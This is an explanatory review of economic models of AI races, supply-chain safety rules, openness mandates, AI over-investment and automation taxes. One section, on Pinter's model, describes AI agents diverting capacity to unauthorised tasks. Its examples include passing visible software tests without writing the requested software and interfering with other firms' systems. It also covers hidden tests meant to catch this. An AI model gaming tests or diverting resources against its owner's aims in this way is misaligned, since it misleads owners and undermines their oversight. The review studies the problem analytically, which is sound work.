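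If the countries are only moderately hostile to each other, or the trailing country has little chance of winning, the trailing country does not take large risks. Helping it catch up then raises the danger by making the race close. If the countries are very hostile and the trailing country is fairly capable, it is willing to take large risks to win. Helping it catch up then reduces the danger, because it can compete without taking such large risks.

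A slowdown by the leader could thus make the world safer or more dangerous, and so could export controls that hold back a rival. The controls may discourage a distant competitor but make a close and hostile one more reckless. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model, so improving relations is safer than trying to manage the size of the lead. But safer technology can raise the risk if it encourages countries to deploy more powerful versions.

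### How people behave in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas online with 338 participants. Players competed in pairs as companies, each choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

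The player who advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round. If both players chose safely, each received 1 point, and if both chose unsafely, each received 2. If only one chose unsafely, that player received 2.4 points and the other received 0.6.

A player who won or tied could lose everything through a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safely would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafely would expect 61, 27 or 7 points each, respectively. Even in the riskiest group, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safely would win the race and raise their expected payoff from 59 to 99 points.

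| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose safely more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a 10% group, whose players did take more risks. This made sense given the payoffs, since at 10% two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

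Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round. This fits the idea that competitors match each other's risks, but it does not show that one player's choice caused the other's, because earlier rounds influence both players. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

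The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen safely. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when players' first-round choices were excluded. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything.

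Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much risk people would take without one. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models of AGI a catastrophe also harms the loser of the race. A direct test of restrictions would let some pairs make binding promises or share the prize, and compare their choices with those of pairs that could do neither.

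## When does a safety rule make AI less safe?

Limits on computing power can make a race between a few firms riskier, and fines can discourage firms from looking for harm. A safety rule can also fail because several companies often share the work of making one AI product. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and specialists adapt it for a field such as medicine or law and sell the result. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which built legal assistants by training OpenAI's models further on their own legal data. For one of them, CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions.

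Both kinds of company can make the product safer. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the specialist can find and correct the errors that matter in its field. A rule that binds one company can change how much of this work the other does.

### When the developer leaves safety to the specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator who sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree on how to share their revenue. Next, the developer brings the AI model to a safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

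In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals s₁. The cost of each company's safety work is the square of the amount it does. If the developer's share of revenue is q, the profits are

developer: q × s₁ − s₀²

specialist: (1 − q) × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Suppose the companies share revenue equally. Without a rule, each does 0.25 of safety work and earns 0.188, and the product's safety is 0.5. The developer would earn less if it did less safety work, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the product would bring in less revenue.

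Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the current level of 0.5. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference. Providing all the safety itself costs the specialist 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in business with a small profit. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, and safety falls to 0.49.

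The table applies the same formulas to other rules, with revenue shared equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
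| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum below 0.375 for the specialist has no effect, because half of such a small revenue is less than the developer already earns. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the specialist lowers safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

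The damage is smaller if the companies can choose a new revenue split once they know the rule. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, they pick the split with the highest joint profit, which gives the developer 88% of the revenue. The developer then does 0.245 of the safety work, almost as much as before, because a specialist with such a small share would withdraw if it had to do more. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the specialist makes no profit. When the companies bargain this way, only a minimum between about 0.44 and 0.5 lowers safety.

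A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. A rule for the developer alone also raises safety, but only to about 0.93, because the developer would withdraw if its own minimum were above 0.68.

With a minimum for each company, as in the last row, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. Without one, both do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise, so they need a rule to make the promises binding. If the rule required a level above 2, however, compliance would cost more than the product could earn, and both companies would abandon the product.

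In another of the paper's examples, one developer supplies three specialists. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and lowers total safety. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevents this and makes the least safe field safer.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Safety again fell when the minimum was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. In further examples where the minimum applied only to the specialist, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

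### When specialists already make up the difference

Weak rules do not backfire in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where one developer supplies an AI model to several competing specialists. The specialists might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and they bear the cost of such accidents. The developer trains the model first and then negotiates a fee with each specialist, which can do more safety training before selling its product.

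Suppose ten specialists each face accident costs of 100/S, where S is the total amount of safety training behind the specialist's product, and each training example costs 1. The developer's examples fit each field less well, so n of them add only √n to each specialist's S. Each specialist wants S to be 10, because at that point another example would cost as much as it saves. If the developer keeps half of what its work saves the specialists, it buys 6.25 examples, which add 2.5 to each specialist's S. Each specialist adds the other 7.5.

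Even without a rule, if the developer did less, the specialists would do more and S would stay at 10, but they would agree to pay only a lower fee. A rule that requires S to be at least 9 therefore changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer does, and the companies fix their shares before either invests. Neither paper tests its prediction on real companies. A regulator could check which prediction is more accurate by seeing whether developers have to lower their fees when their models need more safety work.

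A stricter rule for the specialists does raise safety. If the rule requires S to be 12, each specialist spends 2 more on training and saves 1.67 in accident costs. If using AI is worth 30 to a specialist before these costs, the developer cannot cover its costs once the required S passes about 28. It then leaves the market, and the specialists lose the model.

An audit of the developer's model may save money without making the product safer. Suppose the audit forces the developer to buy 25 examples, which count as 5. The specialists then cut their own training from 7.5 to 5, and S stays at 10. Total spending on training falls from 81 to 75 because one set of examples now serves ten companies. The developer loses 6, and the specialists together gain about 12. The audit would raise safety only if it required more than 100 examples. If the specialists were doing no safety work, any extra safety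 work by the developer would make the product safer.

The same reasoning applies to subsidies. In the example, a subsidy for the specialists' training would raise S, while a modest subsidy for the developer would only move work from the specialists to the developer.

Whether more safety raises welfare depends on whose gains count. Competing specialists do more safety work than is best for their joint profit, because each gains partly by taking customers from the others. The next table gives the best value of S if the specialists' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1). The market provides an S of 10.

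| What counts | Best level of safety training, S |
|---|---|
| The companies' profits | 5.0 |
| Profits and customers' gains from the products | 9.7 |
| The same, minus harm to customers as large as the specialists' own accident costs | 13.2 |

A rule that raised S from 10 to 12 would therefore lower welfare by the second measure and raise it by the third. The figure of 13.2 is based on the assumption that enough training could remove all of the harm. If some harm always remained, the best level would be lower, because people use products more when they are safer and cheaper, and more use would cause more of the harm that training cannot prevent.

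The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes regulators enforce every rule perfectly. If companies could hide unsafe products, they would have less reason to comply than in these examples.

### Rules that require openness

Some rules encourage or require developers to publish parts of their models, such as the weights, training methods or documentation. Openness lets specialists adapt a model more cheaply, but developers may respond by changing their prices or refusing to comply.

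Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, measure openness on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer whose model falls short of a threshold θ pays a penalty p. In practice the penalty may be the cost of duties from which open models are exempt. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless the developer makes money from them. If opening the model would not change the quality of the final product, the developer complies only if p is at least

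θ × [Q₀ + (q − ε − c) × Q₁]

where Q₀ is the quality of the developer's model and Q₁ the quality after the specialist has adapted it. The symbol q is again the developer's share of revenue. Per unit of quality, ε is the gain in reputation from openness and c is the cost of running the model for users. With both qualities at 1, q at 0.5, ε at 0.1 and c at 0.01, a threshold of 0.2 requires a penalty of 0.28, more than half of the developer's profit of 0.49. If the penalty is lower, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed.

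When developers obey a rule, its effect depends on how good the original model is. The table compares the paper's unregulated results with those under an enforced threshold of 0.5, calculated from the same formulas.

| Developer's model | Rule | Quality after adaptation | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (quality 0.1) | None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak (quality 0.1) | Threshold of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
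| Strong (quality 1) | None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Strong (quality 1) | Threshold of 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

With a weak model, both companies gain because the specialist can improve it so much. The specialist is willing to give the developer a larger share of revenue in return for openness, but without a penalty the developer would take that share and then close the model. With a strong model, the developer loses far more than the specialist gains. If the threshold were above about 0.56, the developer of the strong model could not comply at a profit. It would pay the penalty, or withdraw the model if the penalty were too high.

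Qiu and colleagues leave out consumers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, include them in a model with two periods. In the first, a developer chooses a high or low usage fee and decides how open to make its model. In the second, a rival offers a competing model at the low fee. The more the first developer has published, the more cheaply the specialist can adapt the rival's model. But the specialist has also gained experience that helps only with the first developer's model. When both developers charge the low fee, the specialist stays with the first one if

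k × Q ≥ openness

where Q is the specialist's use of the model in the first period and k is how much it learns from each unit of use. A low fee encourages early use, so the developer can publish more and still keep the specialist.

If a mandate requires full openness, which is 1.5 on this paper's scale, the developer loses the specialist whatever fee it charges, so it charges the high fee while it can. The table gives the results for the paper's illustrative numbers, with a high fee of 2.5 and a low fee of 0.5. Welfare is the sum of all three companies' profits and users' gains.

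| Strength of learning, k | Developer's choice without a mandate | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | High fee, full openness | 154 | 154 |
| 0.22 | High fee, openness of 0.38 | 59 | 154 |
| 0.245 | Low fee, openness of 1.23 | 139 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Low fee, openness of 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

In the last row, the developer was already almost fully open, so the mandate mainly raises the fee. The specialist uses the model 42% less in the first period, and the easier switch to the rival later does not make up for this. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*. With these numbers, it occurs only when k is between 0.257 and 0.267 (the highest value they consider). When k is between 0.192 and 0.257, the mandate raises welfare, often by far more than it lowers welfare in the trap.

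The trap can disappear if specialists can reuse their experience with a rival's model, or if they have other running costs. In a variant with slightly different fees, an extra cost of 0.25 per unit of use turns the mandate's effect at k = 0.26 from a loss into a gain. These numbers illustrate the theory and do not come from data on real companies.

Neither model of openness includes the harm that people could do with a published AI model, which Commey subtracts as a separate loss. With k at 0.245, the mandate raises welfare by 15 before this loss, so it would lower welfare if the expected loss from misuse exceeded 15. Requiring developers to give information to a regulator in confidence could avoid much of this loss. It would also be less likely to create an openness trap, which arises because rivals and their customers can use what the developer publishes.

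Rules that lower prices can also lead companies to put less work into their products, because they have less to gain from improving them. Qian and colleagues find that policies to increase price competition between specialists help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Policies that increase competition on quality, for example by stopping companies from exaggerating what their AI can do, help consumers whatever these costs are.

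### How to check a proposed rule

Someone judging a new rule can ask whom it binds, how tightly, who could shift work to whom, and who might leave. Suppose a health ministry allows medical chatbots at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations. It tests only the finished chatbots and sets no requirement for the general models behind them. The chatbots now on the market give one dangerous answer in 1,100 conversations.

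This rule applies only to the specialists and requires slightly less safety than they already provide. Laufer and colleagues predict that safety falls in this situation. A limit of one in 2,000 could not reduce safety unless companies withdrew from the market or evaded the tests, because every chatbot still on sale would have to be safer than today's.

The ministry should next look at the contracts between the developers and the chatbot companies. If a developer's fee stays the same when its model becomes less safe, the developer can leave more of the safety work to the chatbot companies. A separate test of the general model would prevent this. If the fee falls when the model needs more safety work, the developer already has a reason to do its share. Testing the general model might then save the chatbot companies money without making their products safer.

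A limit of one in a million might drive the chatbot companies out of business. Whether that made patients safer would depend on where they went instead. Some would see a doctor, but others might put the same questions to a general-purpose chatbot that the rule does not cover.

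## Does an unregulated market install too much AI?

A firm that installs more AI may affect companies it has no contract with. It may bid up engineers' wages, lower the price of what its competitors sell, or add to a risk that every firm shares. Shared risk is an ordinary externality and leads to too much investment. Price effects are different because what one side loses, the other usually gains. If a firm's hiring raises other firms' wage bills by $1 million, their engineers earn $1 million more.

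Such transfers change total welfare only if the market already has some other problem. Economists have studied two such problems for AI. Some AI agents may not do what their owners want, and some workers who lose their jobs to AI cannot borrow to support themselves while they look for new ones.

### AI agents that divert capacity

In Pinter's model, an AI agent divides the computing capacity A that its firm gives it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test of its software without writing the software that the owner asked for. The agent chooses the amount it diverts, b, to maximise

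m × Π(A − b) + ψ ln(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the useful capacity, and m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits all firms. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. A higher ψ means the agent values this score more, and a lower b₀ means further diversion soon adds little to the score. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

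The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to the score as it takes from expected profit:

m × Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

where Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity. Prices restrain the agent because they raise Π′ when diversion is high. With less useful AI, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes cheaper to staff. Suppose that 1% more useful capacity raises output by 0.2%. If agents diverted half of all capacity, output would fall by 13%, but each remaining unit would be worth 74% more at the margin.

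Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion makes a disaster more likely, for example because agents interfere with other firms' systems. Pinter cites a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. A disaster destroys profits but not the agent's test score, so as the danger grows, m falls and useful work becomes less attractive to the agent.

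Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert either 3% or 87% of capacity under identical conditions. If they expect little diversion, their profits seem safe, so useful work is worth doing. If they expect a lot, they expect to lose those profits, so only the test score matters to them. The chance of a disaster, which destroys 99% of output in this example, is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

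### Why a small common cut raises welfare

An owner who decides how much capacity to install foresees the agent's diversion but takes wages and the shared risk as given. A planner also counts how both change when all firms expand together. Pinter divides the difference between the social and the private return on one more unit of capacity into three gaps:

β(k⁰ − μ) + β(k − k⁰) + βq′x ln ρ

The factor β discounts future income, and μ is the owner's return as a share of output. The proportional rise in output is k⁰ if the shared risk stays the same, and k once the risk has changed too. In the last term, x is the extra diversion, q′ is how much each unit of diversion adds to the chance of a disaster, and ρ is the share of output that survives one.

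The table applies Pinter's formulas to an invented example. Agents divert 10% of capacity, the chance of a disaster is 4.9%, and a disaster destroys half of output. Wages take 40% of revenue, a 1% increase in useful capacity raises output by 0.2%, and b₀ is 10% of capacity. The returns are undiscounted.

| What the calculation includes | Return on 1% more capacity, as a share of output |
|---|---|
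| The owner's own gain | 0.194% |
| Also the effect of higher wages on diversion | 0.189% |
| Also the effect of higher shared risk on diversion | 0.187% |
| Also the greater chance of losing output | 0.135% |

The first gap arises because wages rise when all firms expand, and agents then divert more than each owner expected. The second arises because a greater shared risk makes diversion even more attractive. The third is the harm from the danger itself. In the example, 1% more capacity raises the chance of a disaster by 0.075 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, that is as bad as losing 0.052% of output.

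Owners install capacity until its cost equals their own return. The last 1% of capacity therefore costs society the equivalent of 0.194% of output but returns only 0.135%, so a small cut by all firms raises welfare. A firm that cut its capacity alone would lose profit and hardly change wages or the risk. In Pinter's own one-sector example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity and welfare is highest at 0.86, so cuts much deeper than 14% would do harm.

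Nearly 90% of the difference in the table comes from the third gap, which is an ordinary externality. The first gap disappears if firms hire their staff before the agents allocate capacity. All three gaps disappear if owners can prevent diversion.

### When one industry has too little capacity

The conclusion can change when two industries make goods that people use together. Suppose the makers of consumer devices install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. Useful work then becomes more valuable to the agents at software firms, and they divert less. The device makers do not profit from this, so they install too little capacity.

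In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry, say software, and 0.25% in another, say devices. One more unit of capacity for software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while one more unit for devices lowers it by 0.021. A small expansion in devices raises welfare, and 94% of the gain comes from the effect on prices. When Pinter varied how strongly the agents valued diversion, expanding devices raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases, including 11 in which total diversion rose.

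This exception requires the two goods to be hard to substitute for each other. When wages are 40% of revenue, it disappears if a 1% rise in one good's relative price leads buyers to cut their relative use of it by 3.5% or more. Any industry whose agents divert capacity then expands too much, as in the one-sector model.

A government could influence investment with a charge on each unit of installed capacity and return the money to households. The next table gives the effects of a very small charge, per unit of charge.

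| Industry charged | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on devices lowers welfare because it shrinks the industry whose output restrains the software agents. A common charge on both helps less than a charge on software alone, but it raised welfare in all 27 cases, so it is the safer choice for a government that cannot tell the two kinds of industry apart. The gain is small, with a common charge of 10% of the average cost of installing another unit raising welfare by the equivalent of a 0.047% rise in consumption.

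### Checking the agents instead

Owners could also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests that reveal software written only to pass the visible ones. More checking reduces diversion, but Pinter finds that owners may check too much. When all firms check more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Without shared risk, a small cut in checking by all firms would raise welfare. When there is shared risk, checking also makes a disaster less likely, so the same cut could raise or lower welfare.

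Moving a little money from capacity to checking has a clearer effect, since in the one-sector model it always raises welfare if firms start from the amounts of each that they would choose themselves. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the chance of a disaster fall. An audit requirement would therefore be more certain to help if firms also installed less capacity.

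How much this matters depends on how much capacity agents divert. Pinter had no data on that and instead asked four AI models for estimates about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their twelve sets of central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and none of the twelve sets allows a second, worse outcome.

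These results are mild largely because the inputs were mild. Most of the AI models estimated directly how much agents would divert without shared risk, and all the estimates were low. Pinter had to choose other numbers without asking the models, such as how quickly the agent's score levels off. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. The exercise does not replace measuring what firms' agents do with their capacity.

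### Do job losses justify slower automation?

AI that serves its owner well can still hurt workers. In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%. Output rises by 5% and diversion drops from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, but wages fall by 11%. Everyone in that model keeps a job, whereas in reality people may be out of work for months and need years to learn another occupation.

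*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that this slow adjustment can make automation too fast even for a government that does not care about equality. Suppose a displaced worker earns $30,000 now, expects to earn $45,000 in a few years, and cannot borrow. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar now is worth as much to the worker as $1.50 later. A firm discounts its profits at the market interest rate, so it values a dollar now and a dollar later almost equally. When it automates, it ignores that wages fall just when displaced workers most need the money.

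Beraja and Zorzi fit a detailed version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy taxes investment in automation, which extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

The policy's overall benefit is equivalent to a 0.20% rise in everyone's consumption. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at 4%, twenty times the published figure. In their numerical experiments, the gain was larger when the wages of the two groups of workers diverged faster than they had in the past. Slowing AI would therefore bring a larger gain if it displaces people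 faster than earlier machines did.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, derive a formula for such a tax when the aim is to help the people who lose. The part that comes from displaced workers is

τ = (W/M) × (χ − 1) × ε

where W is the total wages of those who have not yet moved to other work, and M is spending on the technology. An extra dollar is worth χ times as much to these workers as to the average person, and 1% more use of the technology lowers their wages by ε per cent. If W is twice M, χ is 1.2 and ε is 0.2, this part of the tax is 8%. Once half the workers have moved, it is 4% if nothing else has changed. Workers who gain from the technology add a second part, because the tax also shifts income away from them.

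Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs in the United States would have been 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995. It would then have declined, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. Displaced workers lost 1% to 3% of their lifetime welfare without the tax, and would have gained up to 1% with it. The tax lasts so long because only 2.7% of workers a year leave the disrupted jobs for other work. By a similar calculation, Colombia's abrupt opening to trade in 1990 would have been justified only if workers had moved at 20% a year instead of 3%.

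Other economists reach different answers about how long a tax should last, depending on who cannot adapt. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020) use a model in which, as they explained on VoxEU, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. They find in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that the tax should last until today's routine workers retire, because those workers can no longer switch occupations. The best tax then falls to zero, because younger people choose their occupations knowing about robots.

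Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) starts from lasting inequality between people with different abilities. Lehr and Restrepo explain that such inequality can justify a permanent tax. If a technology lowers wages mainly for low earners, taxing it helps them without rewarding people who choose to work less.

### Taxing AI is not the same as slowing its progress

A tax on using a technology can protect wages as well as slower technical progress can, and society loses far less. Suppose firms would use 100 units of a technology at $1 each and 90 units at $1.10. A 10% tax raises $9, which the government can return to households, and society loses about 50 cents on the ten units firms no longer use. If slower progress keeps the cost at $1.10 instead, society loses the $9 as well.

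In their study of routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technical progress, even without a tax. They prove that faster progress always raises welfare when the best taxes are in place. Job losses are therefore a much better argument for temporarily taxing the use of AI than for pausing its development.

A temporary tax on automation may not require a new levy. Beraja and Zorzi note that many governments subsidise investment, so they could reduce the subsidy for automation while workers adjust. South Korea has cut its tax credits for automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that firms can automate too much when labour is taxed more heavily than machines. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 with a worker, including $25 in tax, and $90 with a machine, including $5 in tax. The firm saves $10 by automating, but the machine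 uses $85 of resources where the worker would have used $75. In such cases, reducing automation would raise welfare, as would taxing labour and machines equally.

A tax on all capital would be a poor substitute, because it also discourages investment that makes workers more productive. Atolia et al. (2025) find that lower capital taxes are best for workers during automation, even though transfers to workers fall too. Workers gain only 0.7%, however, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6%.

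### Would transfers or training cost less?

In theory, a government should let automation proceed and compensate the people who lose, rather than impose these taxes. Lehr and Restrepo show that if a government could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, it would have no reason to tax technology. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion when a government can tailor taxes and payments to each worker.

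In practice, governments struggle to identify the losers. The American programme Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of income workers lost to such competition, payments from the programme rose by less than a cent. Broader support, such as unemployment benefits, reaches more people but also weakens the incentive to work. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a government should combine a more generous safety net with a temporary tax.

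Beraja and Zorzi calculate the cost of replacing their tax with wage supplements. Displaced workers would need $19,116 each on average, for a total of $1.1 trillion. Even if the government collected from other workers as much as slower automation would have cost them, it would still be $923 billion short. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. The total is so large partly because more than half of the American workforce held routine jobs in 1980. It also doesn't subtract what later generations would gain from faster automation. If AI displaced a smaller and more easily identified group, such as call-centre staff, supplements might be affordable.

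Retraining has a mixed record, and AI may also reduce training on the job. Junior lawyers and programmers learn by doing simple tasks that AI can now do. If firms save only a little by automating these tasks, later generations can lose more from the missed experience than they gain from the savings. The market may still be efficient, because experienced workers earn more when their skills are scarce. In that case, a policy that protected junior jobs would help future workers but hurt today's senior ones.

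### When layoffs reduce demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) suggests that compensation may not be enough. In its model, displaced workers spend less, and the firms that employed them lose sales. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the lost sales, while its competitors bear the rest.

Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the demand that the industry loses as a result, and N the number of equal-sized firms. The cost of automating a further task rises at a rate k with the share of tasks a firm has already automated. Each firm bears only ℓ/N of the lost demand, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whatever the others do. The share that would maximise the firms' joint profits is lower, at (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task would lead firms to choose that lower share.

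The loss of demand is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's own products, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of 100. AI costs 30 per task, λ is 0.5, seven firms compete, and k is 100.

| Share of lost wages replaced | Automation chosen by firms | Automation best for joint profits | Best tax per task |
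|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 80% | 69% | 60% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | Subsidy of 8.6 |

When lost wages are not fully replaced, firms automate more than is good even for their own profits. The problem grows with the number of competitors and would not exist in an industry with one firm. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely to happen soon, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

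In this model, a universal basic income does not change how much firms automate, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever they choose. A tax on profits does not change their choice either, because it takes the same share in every case. Retraining and wage insurance do narrow the gap, because they replace lost wages. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A tax on automation could also pay for retraining, which would lower the tax needed later.

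The size of the problem depends heavily on λ. Few workers spend half their income on what their own industry sells. If they spent 5%, the best tax in the first row would fall from 30 to 3, and firms would automate 69.5% of tasks when 66.5% would be best. A high λ is more plausible for the whole economy, but then the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their extra profit there is implausible. If owners spend some of it there, the gap between the actual and best levels of automation narrows.

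The paper's measure of welfare also leaves out the gains to some customers. In the basic version of the model, output stays the same, so weaker demand lowers prices, and customers whose incomes have not fallen can buy more. Part of the revenue that firms lose is therefore a transfer to these customers.

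## How good are the numbers that the models need?

Changing one number in the layoff model cut the best tax on automation from 30 to 3. Models of AI risk are just as sensitive to how much growth AI adds, how likely and how large the harm is, how fast people learn about the harm, how much of it firms bear, and how much innovation a rule prevents. Economists have measured how rules affect innovation in other industries, but they have mostly assumed the rest of these numbers.

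### How much growth would AI add?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from about 0.1 extra percentage points a year to growth of more than 30% a year. The lowest, Acemoglu's from 2024, predates the coding agents that many programmers now use. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by 2100. They also cite Tom Davidson's earlier estimate of a 30% chance, which assumes that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

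One of their arguments treats AI systems as workers that an economy can build. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI that replaces one worker is at most

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, using an estimate of how many calculations the human brain performs and the price of computer hardware. Society then needs to save 20% of its output, which is a normal rate for Western countries. If the AI needed ten times as much computation, society would have to save everything it produced. If it needed a tenth as much, 4% would be enough. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate about the brain.

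The next table shows what these differences mean in Jones's simple model, in which the planner never starts the AI if the yearly extinction risk exceeds one-sixth of the growth rate.

| Source of the growth figure | Growth from AI, per year | Yearly extinction risk above which the AI stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Consultancy forecast used by Acemoglu and Lensman | 0.6% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
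| Jones's assumption | 10% | 1.7% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 5% |

Evidence from firms supports the lower figures for now, since most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on productivity. But this is weak evidence about AI that could replace most workers, so a model of the whole century has to allow for much faster growth.

Advocates often choose forecasts that suit them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants American states to regulate AI less, cites projections that AI could raise global GDP by 2% to 10% in the next few years, or 0.2 to 1 percentage points a year if spread over ten years. These figures cover the whole expected benefit of AI, but a rule would cost only the part it prevented.

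### How likely is a catastrophe?

The probabilities in the models are judgements rather than observed frequencies. They come from an invented number (Jones), an older survey of experts (Acemoglu and Lensman), one group's scenario (Gan) and the answers of AI models (Pinter). None of these is good enough to support a single best estimate.

A probability of extinction is also hard to use unless it comes with a time period. A 20% chance over ten years is a hazard of 2.2% a year, while the same chance over fifty years is 0.45% a year. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner would never start the AI at the higher hazard and would run it for 12 years at the lower one.

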